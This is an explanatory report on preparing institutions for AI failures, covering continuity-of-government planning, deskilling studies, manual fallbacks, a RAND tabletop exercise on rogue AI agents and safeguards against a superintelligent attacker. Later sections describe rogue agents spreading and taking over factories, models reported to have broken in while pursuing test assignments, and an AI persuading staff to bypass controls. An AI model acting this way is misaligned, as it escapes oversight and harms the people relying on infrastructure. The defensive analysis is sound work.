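Pandemics are the only global disaster in which many places have tried to act as refuges. In 1918 American Samoa and New Caledonia kept the influenza pandemic out with strict quarantines and had no deaths from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship with infected passengers land and lost about a fifth of its people. All three were remote, so distance alone does not explain the difference.

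Baum and Vanessa Adams later studied two modern cases in *Pandemic Refuges*, which covers the first two years of COVID-19. They chose China and Western Australia because both had kept infections very low despite having little else in common. Western Australia is sparsely populated and surrounded by sea and desert, while China has 1.4 billion people and long land borders. Both governments could control movement and were strongly motivated to do so. Western Australia restricted entry even from other Australian states for most of the period from April 2020 to March 2022, and recorded fewer than 20 COVID deaths before it reopened.

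Neither place was self-sufficient. Both isolated their populations but kept trading heavily with the outside world, and Western Australia went on shipping iron ore to China, its largest customer. This is good evidence that a selective barrier can work for two years, but little evidence that either place could have survived if the rest of the world had stopped producing.

The same approach is harder to apply to AI. Cargo rarely spread the virus, so a port could unload a ship while keeping its crew apart from local people, but software can itself carry the fault. A utility could safely accept weather readings as plain numbers and check that they were plausible, but it could not inspect a new AI model in the same way. If it refused an update, it might also miss a repair it needed.

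Isolation gave both governments time, and its lasting value depended on how they used that time. Western Australia reopened after vaccinating more than 90% of adults. China dropped most of its controls suddenly in December 2022, when many of its oldest people had not had a booster dose. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in five weeks, and outside researchers estimated that the true toll was far higher.

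### Which AI failures could a store or refuge help with?

Like any set of offline copies, a remote store is most useful against a spreading compromise or a defect that arrived in an update. If the store holds a non-AI method, such as the utility's old forecasting program, it can also help when a model was defective from the start. A stored model or manual can replace a lost shared service only where staff can retrieve it before the outage ends and have the equipment and skills to use it.

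CrowdStrike's faulty update affected New Zealand's banks despite the country's distance from other countries. Remote places can be more exposed to the loss of a shared service because they have fewer connections. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable, and repairs took about five weeks. A small island hospital that relied on an AI model hosted abroad would have lost access to it throughout the outage, and the nearest replacement staff would have been a long flight away.

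People on a remote island might do better if a computer virus or a mistaken command turned a large force of military drones against civilians. Turchin and Green suggest that islands without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. This depends on the drones' range and on nobody resupplying them. Beckstead concludes that a refuge would be of limited use against a hostile AI that could reach the island and resupply its drones.

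## Continuity-of-government planning

After a disaster, someone needs the legal authority to decide what to repair first. Continuity-of-government plans try to ensure that such a person exists, that others recognise their authority and that they have somewhere to work. The United States has made these plans since the early Cold War, and much of its current guidance is public.

### How the American system works

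The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets continuity planning rules for executive agencies. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024) starts from eight national essential functions, such as keeping all three branches of government working, defending the country and stabilising the economy. Each agency lists the work it can't postpone even in an emergency, and decides how long each task can stop before the agency's mission seriously suffers.

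A companion directive, FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), explains how to keep that work going. Each agency writes orders of succession, which list at least three positions whose holders can take over a leadership post. The lists name positions rather than individuals so that they stay valid when people leave. Where possible, they should include someone who works far from headquarters. Successors also need a written delegation of authority, which states what they may decide and when their power begins and ends.

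If an agency loses its headquarters, it can move its usual staff to an alternate site. It can also transfer authority and duties to a trained team in another region, which FEMA calls devolution. Devolution can be almost immediate because nobody has to travel. FEMA now also encourages agencies to spread their everyday work across several places, because relocation works poorly when a disaster comes without warning. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) offers similar planning advice to organisations outside the federal government.

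The main targets are:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Have all essential functions running | Within 12 hours of activation |
| Account for continuity staff | Within 12 hours |
| Account for all employees in the affected area | Within 5 days |
| Keep essential functions running | At least 30 days, or until normal work resumes |
| Test contact lists | Monthly |
| Test main and backup communications | Quarterly |
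| Test power, water and fuel at alternate sites | Yearly |
| Exercise the functions that support the eight national ones | Yearly |
| Exercise other essential functions | Every two years |

The 30-day minimum is about a third of Australia's three-month target for infrastructure operators.

Agencies also plan four ways to communicate and try them in order, for example the internet, mobile phones, satellite phones and finally mobile radio. If an agency has three successors, and each is unreachable one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three are unreachable at once one time in a thousand. If they all also depend on a phone network that fails one time in a hundred, the risk is about eleven times as high. A radio that doesn't use that network removes most of the extra risk.

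FEMA issued these directives in August 2024 to implement a presidential policy from 2016. President Biden signed a newer continuity policy on 19 January 2025, and two months later President Trump ordered a review of continuity policies, including Biden's. The review was due by 15 September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts in Federal Role*. Its outcome does not appear to be public.

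### What went wrong on 11 September 2001

At about 10 a.m. on 11 September 2001, after planes had hit the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the White House asked for continuity-of-government measures. President George W. Bush had just left Florida on Air Force One. The 9/11 Commission found that he could not reach some senior officials for a time, and that his line to Vice President Dick Cheney in the White House shelter kept cutting out. A mistaken report that Air Force One was a target added to the confusion.

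On 11 September 2001, the United States still had a lawful leadership, but its orders did not always reach the people who had to carry them out. By the time Vice President Cheney authorised the military to shoot down hijacked planes, the last one had already crashed, and commanders did not pass the order to the fighter pilots they had sent to Washington. The Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration had been holding separate conference calls, and before 10 a.m. none of the calls included the right officials from both.

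Relocation had its own problems. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that about 100 civilian managers at a time had been living and working at two fortified sites outside the capital. The sites had plenty of food and water and could generate their own power, but managers arriving at one found far too few phone lines and computers several generations old that could not connect to current government databases. Although the site was isolated enough to survive an attack, years of little use had left it poorly equipped for governing.

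New York City lost its emergency operations centre because it was in the World Trade Center complex. Staff set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier within days, helped by having already reserved the pier for a drill that week.

### The bunker under the Greenbrier hotel

Around 1960 the government built Congress its own bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia about 400 kilometres from Washington by road. The bunker had room for more than 1,000 people, and the technicians who maintained it posed as television repairmen. On 31 May 1992 the Washington Post published Ted Gup's account of the site, and the government soon began to close it.

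The bunker could not have survived a direct nuclear hit, so it depended on the Soviet Union not knowing where it was. That protection ended when a single newspaper article revealed the location. The bunker was also too far away, because Soviet missiles could have reached Washington in about half an hour, long before most members of Congress could reach the hotel.

A hostile AI might find such a site sooner than a reporter did, for example by searching purchase records, satellite images and phone locations. FEMA publicly acknowledges some continuity sites. FEMA (2020) describes Mount Weather, in Virginia, as ready to support government functions at all times.

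Secrecy can also conflict with legitimacy. The White House's *Designation of Officials of the Office of Personnel Management* (2025) lists, in order, the officials who may run the government's personnel agency if its director cannot. Because the list is public, anyone can check who is lawfully in charge, but an attacker can also use it to choose whom to impersonate.

### Remote work in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic left offices and networks intact but made it dangerous for people to work in the same building. Alternate sites would have posed the same danger, so agencies had employees work from home. About 45% of federal employees teleworked in fiscal year 2020, roughly twice the share of the year before.

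The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, once found agencies poorly prepared to telework in an emergency, partly because they lacked specific guidance, according to Computerwoche's *GAO*. When GAO reviewed 12 agencies in 2021, it found that they had struggled at first to connect so many people but had generally overcome the problems. Paper-based work was harder to shift to telework, and by mid-May 2020 the tax agency had a backlog of about 4.7 million paper returns.

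Remote work spread employees across many thousands of homes, but it also made agencies more dependent on commercial internet services and shared login systems. FEMA's 2024 directive says that telework should not be an agency's only or main fallback, because a power or communications failure could stop it.

Starting in March 2020, Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then compromised nine federal agencies. By the time a private security company discovered the attack in December, agencies had worked through the pandemic for about nine months without knowing that some of their networks were compromised. CISA then ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software.

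### What audits and exercises found

The best public audit of the plans is more than 20 years old. GAO assessed 34 plans that agencies had in place on 1 October 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks. Each agency identified between 3 and 399 functions as essential. According to Government Executive's *GAO* (2004), 23 of the largest civilian agencies lacked adequate plans. All but three had documented parts of a plan, but none could show that it was following FEMA's guidance.

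An agency that lists 399 essential functions has not really decided what to do first, while one that lists only three may have left out something that people depend on.

FEMA also runs government-wide exercises. GAO (2007) reviewed Forward Challenge, a June 2006 exercise in which agencies could activate their plans, send staff to alternate sites and perform essential functions there. Such an exercise can reveal missing equipment or untrained staff. It is less useful for testing whether officials would notice a hidden fault, because they already know that an emergency has begun. Researchers have since run simulated cabinet exercises on AI crises.

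### Sweden asks more people to keep working

Sweden also plans to keep lawful authority in wartime, when a delegation of 51 members of parliament can replace the full chamber of 349. But Swedish planning covers much more of society. Whoever provides a service in normal times has to keep providing it in a crisis, so the 290 municipalities must continue services such as care for older people. In wartime, the state can require most residents aged 16 to 70 to help. In November 2024, it began sending every household a brochure that advises people to store supplies for at least a week.

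In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired US Army officer George Franco writes that Sweden and Taiwan have prepared their citizens better than the United States has. American regions usually help one another after a disaster, but Franco warns that an AI-enabled attack could hit many of them at once, so communities would have to rely more on themselves.

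A government-appointed commission in Sweden found that responsibility for the care of older people was fragmented, which made it harder to protect them during the pandemic. Local services can keep running without orders from the capital, but they may still need someone to coordinate them and distribute scarce equipment.

Sweden's brochure also tells people in advance that if the country is attacked, any message saying that resistance has ended is false. People then don't have to work out whether such a message is genuine. The utility could adopt a similar rule and ignore any instruction from an AI system to disable the backup control room. No war has tested Sweden's rule, and a rigid rule at the utility could cause trouble if the backup really were faulty.

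### Would an AI failure activate a plan?

FEMA gives examples of events that might activate a continuity plan, including a foreign threat, a cyber incident, severe weather and a power or IT outage. A cloud failure that shut down an agency's AI would probably count as an IT outage. But neither FEMA directive sets requirements specific to AI or lists distrust of a system's output as a trigger. Some agencies may go further in their own plans, but they protect the details.

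FEMA's targets also exclude the time it takes to notice an emergency, because the 12 hours begin when an agency activates its plan. The SolarWinds compromise went undiscovered for about nine months, so cutting the activation target from 12 hours to one would have shortened the total delay by less than 0.2%.

FEMA requires agencies to set criteria in advance so that staff can activate a plan when leaders are unavailable. A similar rule for the utility's forecasts could help with silent faults. If evening demand exceeded the AI's forecast by more than 5% two days in a row, the shift supervisor would switch to the conventional program without asking anyone. The rule would sometimes cause an unnecessary switch, but nobody would first have to prove that the model was faulty. Because the rule requires two days of errors, it would not help on the first cold evening.

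Alternate sites offer less protection against shared software defects. FEMA tells agencies to check whether each site is isolated enough from the main one, including by examining dependencies such as water, power and supply chains. It also requires the site to provide the systems and configurations that staff use every day. This helps people continue familiar work after a fire, but it would reproduce a shared software defect at the alternate site.

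FEMA's method for ranking risks could also understate a correlated AI failure. Its simplified formula multiplies likelihood, vulnerability and impact, each of which agencies can score from 1 to 5. Suppose ten agencies use the same model, and each scores a defect in it as 2, 4 and 4. Each records a risk of 32 out of 125, which its leaders may decide to accept. None of the worksheets shows that all ten functions could fail on the same day. FEMA does ask officials to look for dependencies between agencies, but they would find this one only if they listed the model as a dependency.

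For unfamiliar threats, FEMA recommends planning for effects, such as the loss of a building or computer system, whatever the cause. This "all-hazards" approach suits AI because nobody can list every way a model might fail. Federal infrastructure policy is moving away from all-hazards planning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) calls for a "risk-informed" approach, and its *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) rejects planning around "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Ranking risks can stop agencies from wasting money on improbable disasters, but officials could also leave out a correlated AI failure if they consider it too speculative.

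### Authority without the ability to do the work

Continuity plans preserve the power to make a small number of decisions. One of FEMA's examples is an operations centre where 12 people can live and work for 30 days. If a defective model were giving bad advice to hundreds of banks and utilities, those 12 people might have the authority to order them to stop using it, but they could not take over assessing the banks' loans or forecasting the utilities' demand.

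The Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021 showed this difference. The federal government was working normally and quickly relaxed limits on fuel-truck drivers' hours, but trucks could replace only a small part of what the pipeline carried. Franco suggests that a key lapse may have been the company's failure to plan adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand.

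## People and institutions that can work without AI

Colonial Pipeline's chief executive told Congress in June 2021 that many of the employees who had once run the pipeline by hand were retiring or had already left. Other companies could lose the knowledge needed to operate without AI as it takes over more of their work.

A non-AI fallback consists of trained people, written procedures, tools that work offline, authority to switch over, and drills. At the utility with the faulty forecasts, at least two engineers on each shift would know how to estimate demand without the model. They would have a printed guide and the old forecasting program on a laptop. The shift supervisor could stop using the model without asking anyone, and each shift would practise the switch. The parts depend on one another, since a supervisor is unlikely to switch off the model if nobody in the room can estimate demand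 without it.

### Without AI or without computers

People often describe any fallback as working "by hand", but losing AI is much less disruptive than losing every computer. The utility's staff would work quite differently in the two cases:

| Task | Without AI | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Run a simple program using temperature and recent use | Look up similar days in printed tables |
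| Send out repair crews | Use ordinary scheduling software | Use telephones and paper maps |
| Operate substations | Send commands from the control room | Drive to each substation and work the switches |

A shared defect in a model would require institutions to work only without AI, but a spreading compromise could force them to work without ordinary computers too. Most of the evidence on emergency manual work comes from cyberattacks that disabled ordinary computers, so it may overstate what an institution would lose if only its AI failed. It could also understate the difficulty, because the staff in those cases lost their records and controls but were still used to making the decisions themselves.

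### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken human skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors performed when the AI was off (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

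Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 in a trial that turned it on or off by date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all, and each had done more than 2,000 in their career.

Before they began using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so the AI seemed to help compared with unassisted work from the same months, but not compared with the doctors' earlier work.

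The comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

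The drop was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, which may have reflected a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After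 adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was not significantly different from their initial one.

For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval roughly rules out a lasting drop of more than five points, so a permanent loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group's almost two years of learning could hide a loss. The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which found no decline in performance in examinations without AI.

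Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade once the AI is gone. An unexpected outage would be more like the Polish case, because staff would have relied on the AI the day before. They might perform worst in the first hours or days, when mistakes could matter most. None of the three studies covers people who have used AI for a decade or who learned the job with it.

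### What airline pilots remember

Aviation has a longer history of automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but they had much more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. When the flight computer was unavailable, only one flew the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading.

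The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Every pilot remarked on a faulty altimeter, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots slowed down enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

Attention seems to matter. The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. However, the study included only 16 pilots, and it cannot show how much skill they had lost because it had no results from before they used automation.

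Another possible explanation is practice. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but none practised navigating without the computer. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that found a similar pattern. After four months without flying, pilots could still handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise problems had deteriorated significantly.

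Pilots' manual flying skills also fade if they use them too rarely. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. Inside Science reports that some airlines now encourage pilots to turn off automation occasionally.

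The utility's engineers might similarly remember how to run the old forecasting program but not notice that a broken thermometer was feeding it the wrong temperature. Their drills should therefore include false readings and unfamiliar problems as well as the steps for switching programs.

### When people had to take over

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power in one to six hours. The companies failed to deliver about 73 megawatt-hours, or roughly 0.015% of Ukraine's daily electricity use.

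The Ukrainian crews succeeded partly because their substations still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Restoring power was also fairly simple, since the grid was undamaged and the crews only had to close the breakers. But the hackers had destroyed software in devices that linked some substations to the control rooms, so staff had to operate those sites by hand for months. A utility that had cut its field crews could have restored power once and then struggled to keep the grid running.

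On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the aluminium company Norsk Hydro's computers in about 40 countries. The smelters kept running at near-normal levels with more manual work. Output in the division that presses aluminium into shapes fell to about half. A week after the attack it was back to 70–80%, although the unit making building products had almost stopped. Some retired workers returned to help run machines the old way. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and estimated that the attack cost it 550–650 million Norwegian kroner in the first half of the year.

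Hospitals cannot wait a week to regain half their capacity. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began.

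Neprash and colleagues estimate that the death rate rose by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.7%. That is 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients, though the confidence intervals range from about 4 to 23. The estimates were similar when the researchers left out the two largest attacks.

*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gives more detail on 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In the first week, 26% fewer patients arrived by ambulance, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. The draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so some attacks may have hastened deaths that would have happened soon anyway.

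According to the draft, nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients displaced from these hospitals, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. If one fault disabled every hospital in a region, displaced patients would have no nearby hospital to go to, and the harm could be much greater. Rural patients may already be in this position, because the next hospital is usually farther away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that attacks disrupted rural hospitals about as much as urban ones.

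American hospitals generally have paper procedures for computer failures, so the extra deaths probably occurred despite some preparation. If a hospital lost only its AI, staff would still have patient records, scans and electronic prescriptions, so the harm should be smaller, as long as enough doctors and nurses can interpret the scans and decide which patients to see first.

### Nordic shops that can sell without a network

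Sweden and Norway are trying to preserve simple ways to pay. Few Swedes still use cash, and card payments normally need a connection to the bank. Sweden's central bank agreed with banks, card companies and retailers that by 1 July 2026 people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a network failure of up to seven days. Since October 2024, Norwegian law has given customers a stronger right to pay in cash in shops.

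In an offline card payment, the shop's terminal checks the card and PIN, stores the transaction and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. The bank can't check the customer's balance or run its AI fraud model before the sale, so it limits how much customers can spend offline. Customers can still buy food, and the bank accepts some losses from fraud and unpaid purchases.

Offline cards still require working terminals and electricity. Cash can work without either, but only if shops keep change on hand and have staff who can handle a sale without the till. Customers also need to carry cash, and fewer do as card payments improve. A legal right to pay cash helps keep it in use between emergencies, which is better preparation than storing banknotes.

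### Testing people before AI takes over a plant

Small utilities may need drills most because they have the fewest specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a "Day Without Internet", in which operators practise working manually. Its project on vulnerable life-safety services runs until 10 December 2026 and will publish its recommendations afterwards. A utility could run a day without AI in the same way, with much less preparation.

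Industrial plants could face a stricter test. In early 2022 an AI system controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional safety equipment can shut such a plant down without AI, but a fallback also has to keep it producing. A proposal from the AI safety community would require staff to show that they can run a plant for 72 hours without AI. The test might work like this:

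1. Before the AI takes control, managers measure how well staff run the plant without it.
2. They write down which signs of trouble, such as faulty sensor data or unstable pressure, mean that operators must switch it off.
3. On an ordinary working day, a supervisor switches the AI off and times how long operators take to gain stable control.
4. Staff run the plant for three days, so that night shifts and newer employees take part.
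5. When the AI returns, it only gives advice at first, and operators compare its advice with their own decisions.

Without the measurement before the AI arrives, managers would have nothing to compare later drills with, as in the study of airline pilots. The test should also use whichever staff are on duty. If managers announced the drill and brought in their best operators, they would learn little about how the plant would cope on a Sunday night.

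Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI handle routine infrastructure work under supervision but require human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as restoring service. They say this requires substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. People need this training because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983, automation leaves them with the hardest cases and takes away the easy ones they used to practise on.

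People could stay in practice by doing some of the routine work themselves every week. For example, a utility's engineers could prepare one day's forecast each week before seeing the AI's. Comparing the two would also give them another way to catch defects that might otherwise go unnoticed.

### The case for AI-free zones

Tegan Maharaj, an AI researcher with a background in ecology, argues that society should expect AI disasters and prepare for them. In a short talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj calls for physical and online AI-free zones and says "we should always have a working human backup". Maharaj also recommends giving decision-making power to a more diverse set of people, which would make groupthink less likely.

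Maharaj's main argument is that if an institution has no other way to do the work, switching off its AI costs so much that nobody will do it. Suppose the utility's managers think there is a 10% chance that the forecasting model is faulty, and that a fault would cost $5 million. The expected cost of leaving the model on is then $500,000. They will leave it on if switching it off would cost $2 million in lost service, but they will switch it off if staff can take over for $100,000. The fallback therefore makes the utility safer even if the engineers' forecasts are worse than a working model's.

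Maharaj wants backups at every level, from individuals and communities to countries, and prefers measures that carry little risk of their own. Research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more capable, but training people to work without it does not. In the talk, Maharaj only sketches what an AI-free zone would look like and gives no evidence about how well one would work.

A town clinic that never uses AI would be one example. Its staff would work without AI every day, so they would need few drills, and nearby hospitals could compare its diagnoses with their own. But it would still depend on suppliers and laboratories that use AI, and it might struggle to compete with cheaper clinics. During an AI failure, it could take only a small share of a large hospital's patients, so a region would need many such clinics or a way to decide who gets treated first.

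### How long would the ability last?

Individuals can lose some skills within months. The 1971 experiment suggests four months without practice can weaken a pilot's grasp of procedures, so yearly drills may be too infrequent for difficult work. But relearning is probably much faster than learning the first time, and the Norwegian doctors did well after they stopped using AI.

An institution loses the ability to work without AI more slowly, as the people who have it leave. Suppose the utility has 40 employees who can work without AI and needs ten of them in an emergency. If 8% of those remaining leave each year and their replacements never learn the skill, about 20 remain after eight years and fewer than ten after 17. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that those who stay forget nothing.

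Staff cuts can end the fallback much sooner. If AI lets the utility keep only 12 of the 40, the number falls below ten in the third year. The remaining staff might be fully skilled, but there would be too few of them to do the work. If the cuts come gradually, as Pendleton and colleagues expect, managers may not notice when too few people are left.

An institution that adopted AI recently and kept its staff can probably work without it for several years, though less well than before. After ten or twenty years, it could do so only if it had deliberately trained new people. Norsk Hydro was able to call back retired workers, but that option also disappears within a decade or so. A utility could have new engineers spend their first year forecasting without AI while older colleagues are still there to teach them.

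## Exercises and expert analysis of a hostile AI

The utility's older engineers know how to work without AI, but nobody has experience of an AI that seeks out and disables backups, because no such case is known. The evidence about this threat comes from exercises, arguments and assessments of current models.

The incidents so far have been milder. In September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents, which act outside human control. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Painter is president of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, its models were pursuing test assignments and did not try to hide. Even so, Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026, and the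 company did not find it until August. An AI that hid its actions could go unnoticed for longer.

### A simulated cabinet faces a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members.

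Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

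In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's rapid help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so the players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

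They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These were to isolate data centres that might be compromised, strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and plan how to stop dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolation has the advantage that a utility can cut its outside connections before anyone has identified the attacker.

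But the players did not know what to disconnect. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure but had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular machines quickly, because private companies own them and many may come from abroad. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, though two groups worried about the effects on security and civil rights.

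Once the players learned that an AI was responsible, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. All four groups wanted clean backups for restoring critical infrastructure. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. The players concluded that the country would have to build such backups and communication systems before a crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes this as a common finding of its research on advanced AI.

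In every run, at least some players also wanted to use AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. This would require a compute island with a model the attackers had not reached, as well as people who could work without AI.

Players also worried that other countries would take advantage of the crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that resilience could help deter AI-fuelled conflict. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race to advanced AI.

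### What the exercise can show

Rich Girven, writing in the newsletter of RAND's centre on advanced AI, describes such exercises as evidence of how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty. Robot Insurgency is useful evidence of this kind because it showed which information officials would ask for first and where their plans would conflict. A list of technical vulnerabilities would not have shown either.

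The RAND exercise provides almost no evidence that isolation would work. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so the AI spread regardless of what the players decided. A group that ordered every suspect data centre to disconnect in the first turn would still have found the agents everywhere a week later. The agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all four faced essentially the same scenario and the same research team interpreted the notes.

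Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might have better tools for identifying the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would show whether preparation changes officials' decisions. To test whether the preparation would work, RAND would need an opposing team that could choose its targets and react, like the professional hackers in DARPA's power-grid exercises. Even then, a human team could not fully represent an AI more capable than its members.

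### Safeguards that rely on mathematics and physics

A different approach is to look for defences that would work however intelligent the attacker was. Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their RAND paper on this question in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*. They hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible against a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses human intellect, but do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

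Their reasoning starts from limits that apply to every attacker. Some calculations would take any computer too long to finish, a message can't reveal information it doesn't contain, and an AI needs some physical means of acting on the world. Engineers could design basic components that rely on these limits, combine them into larger systems, and state exactly which abilities they assume the attacker has.

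In the paper's example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume greater abilities for AIvan, Alice and Bob add more protection. They move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

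A one-time pad works even against unlimited intelligence. Suppose the utility's main control room sends its backup a single digit, 1 for "disconnect" or 0 for "stay connected". Before sending it, staff look up the next random digit in the key. If that digit is 1, they reverse the message, and if it is 0, they leave it alone. An eavesdropper is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 whatever the order was, so

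P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

and reading the intercepted text provides no help in guessing the order. But the key has to be truly random, and staff have to deliver it to both sites and keep it secret. The pad also protects only the contents of the message. If an attacker cut the line, the order would not arrive at all.

An AI might also persuade or deceive someone into bypassing a control. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that every attempt risks detection, especially if several people have to approve an action. For illustration, suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading an employee on each attempt, and a 30% chance that the attempt fails and someone reports it. It would eventually succeed before anyone reported it in 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, of cases. If it had to persuade three employees at once, and their decisions were independent, its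 chance per attempt would fall to 0.8%, and its overall chance to less than 3%. But requiring three approvals would add no protection if an argument that convinced one employee always convinced the others, which might be close to true if all three consulted the same AI assistant.

These layers are meant to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect. If staff have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, delaying the intruder by 30 days gives them a 79% chance, provided the intruder doesn't disable the alarms in the meantime.

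One objection is that people have already defeated safeguards of this kind. Stuxnet got past an air gap, and ordinary criminals regularly trick employees into giving them access. A safeguard that has failed against human attackers may well fail against a more capable AI. The mathematics of a one-time pad would still hold, but the utility would depend on the people and equipment around the pad, which is where such safeguards usually fail.

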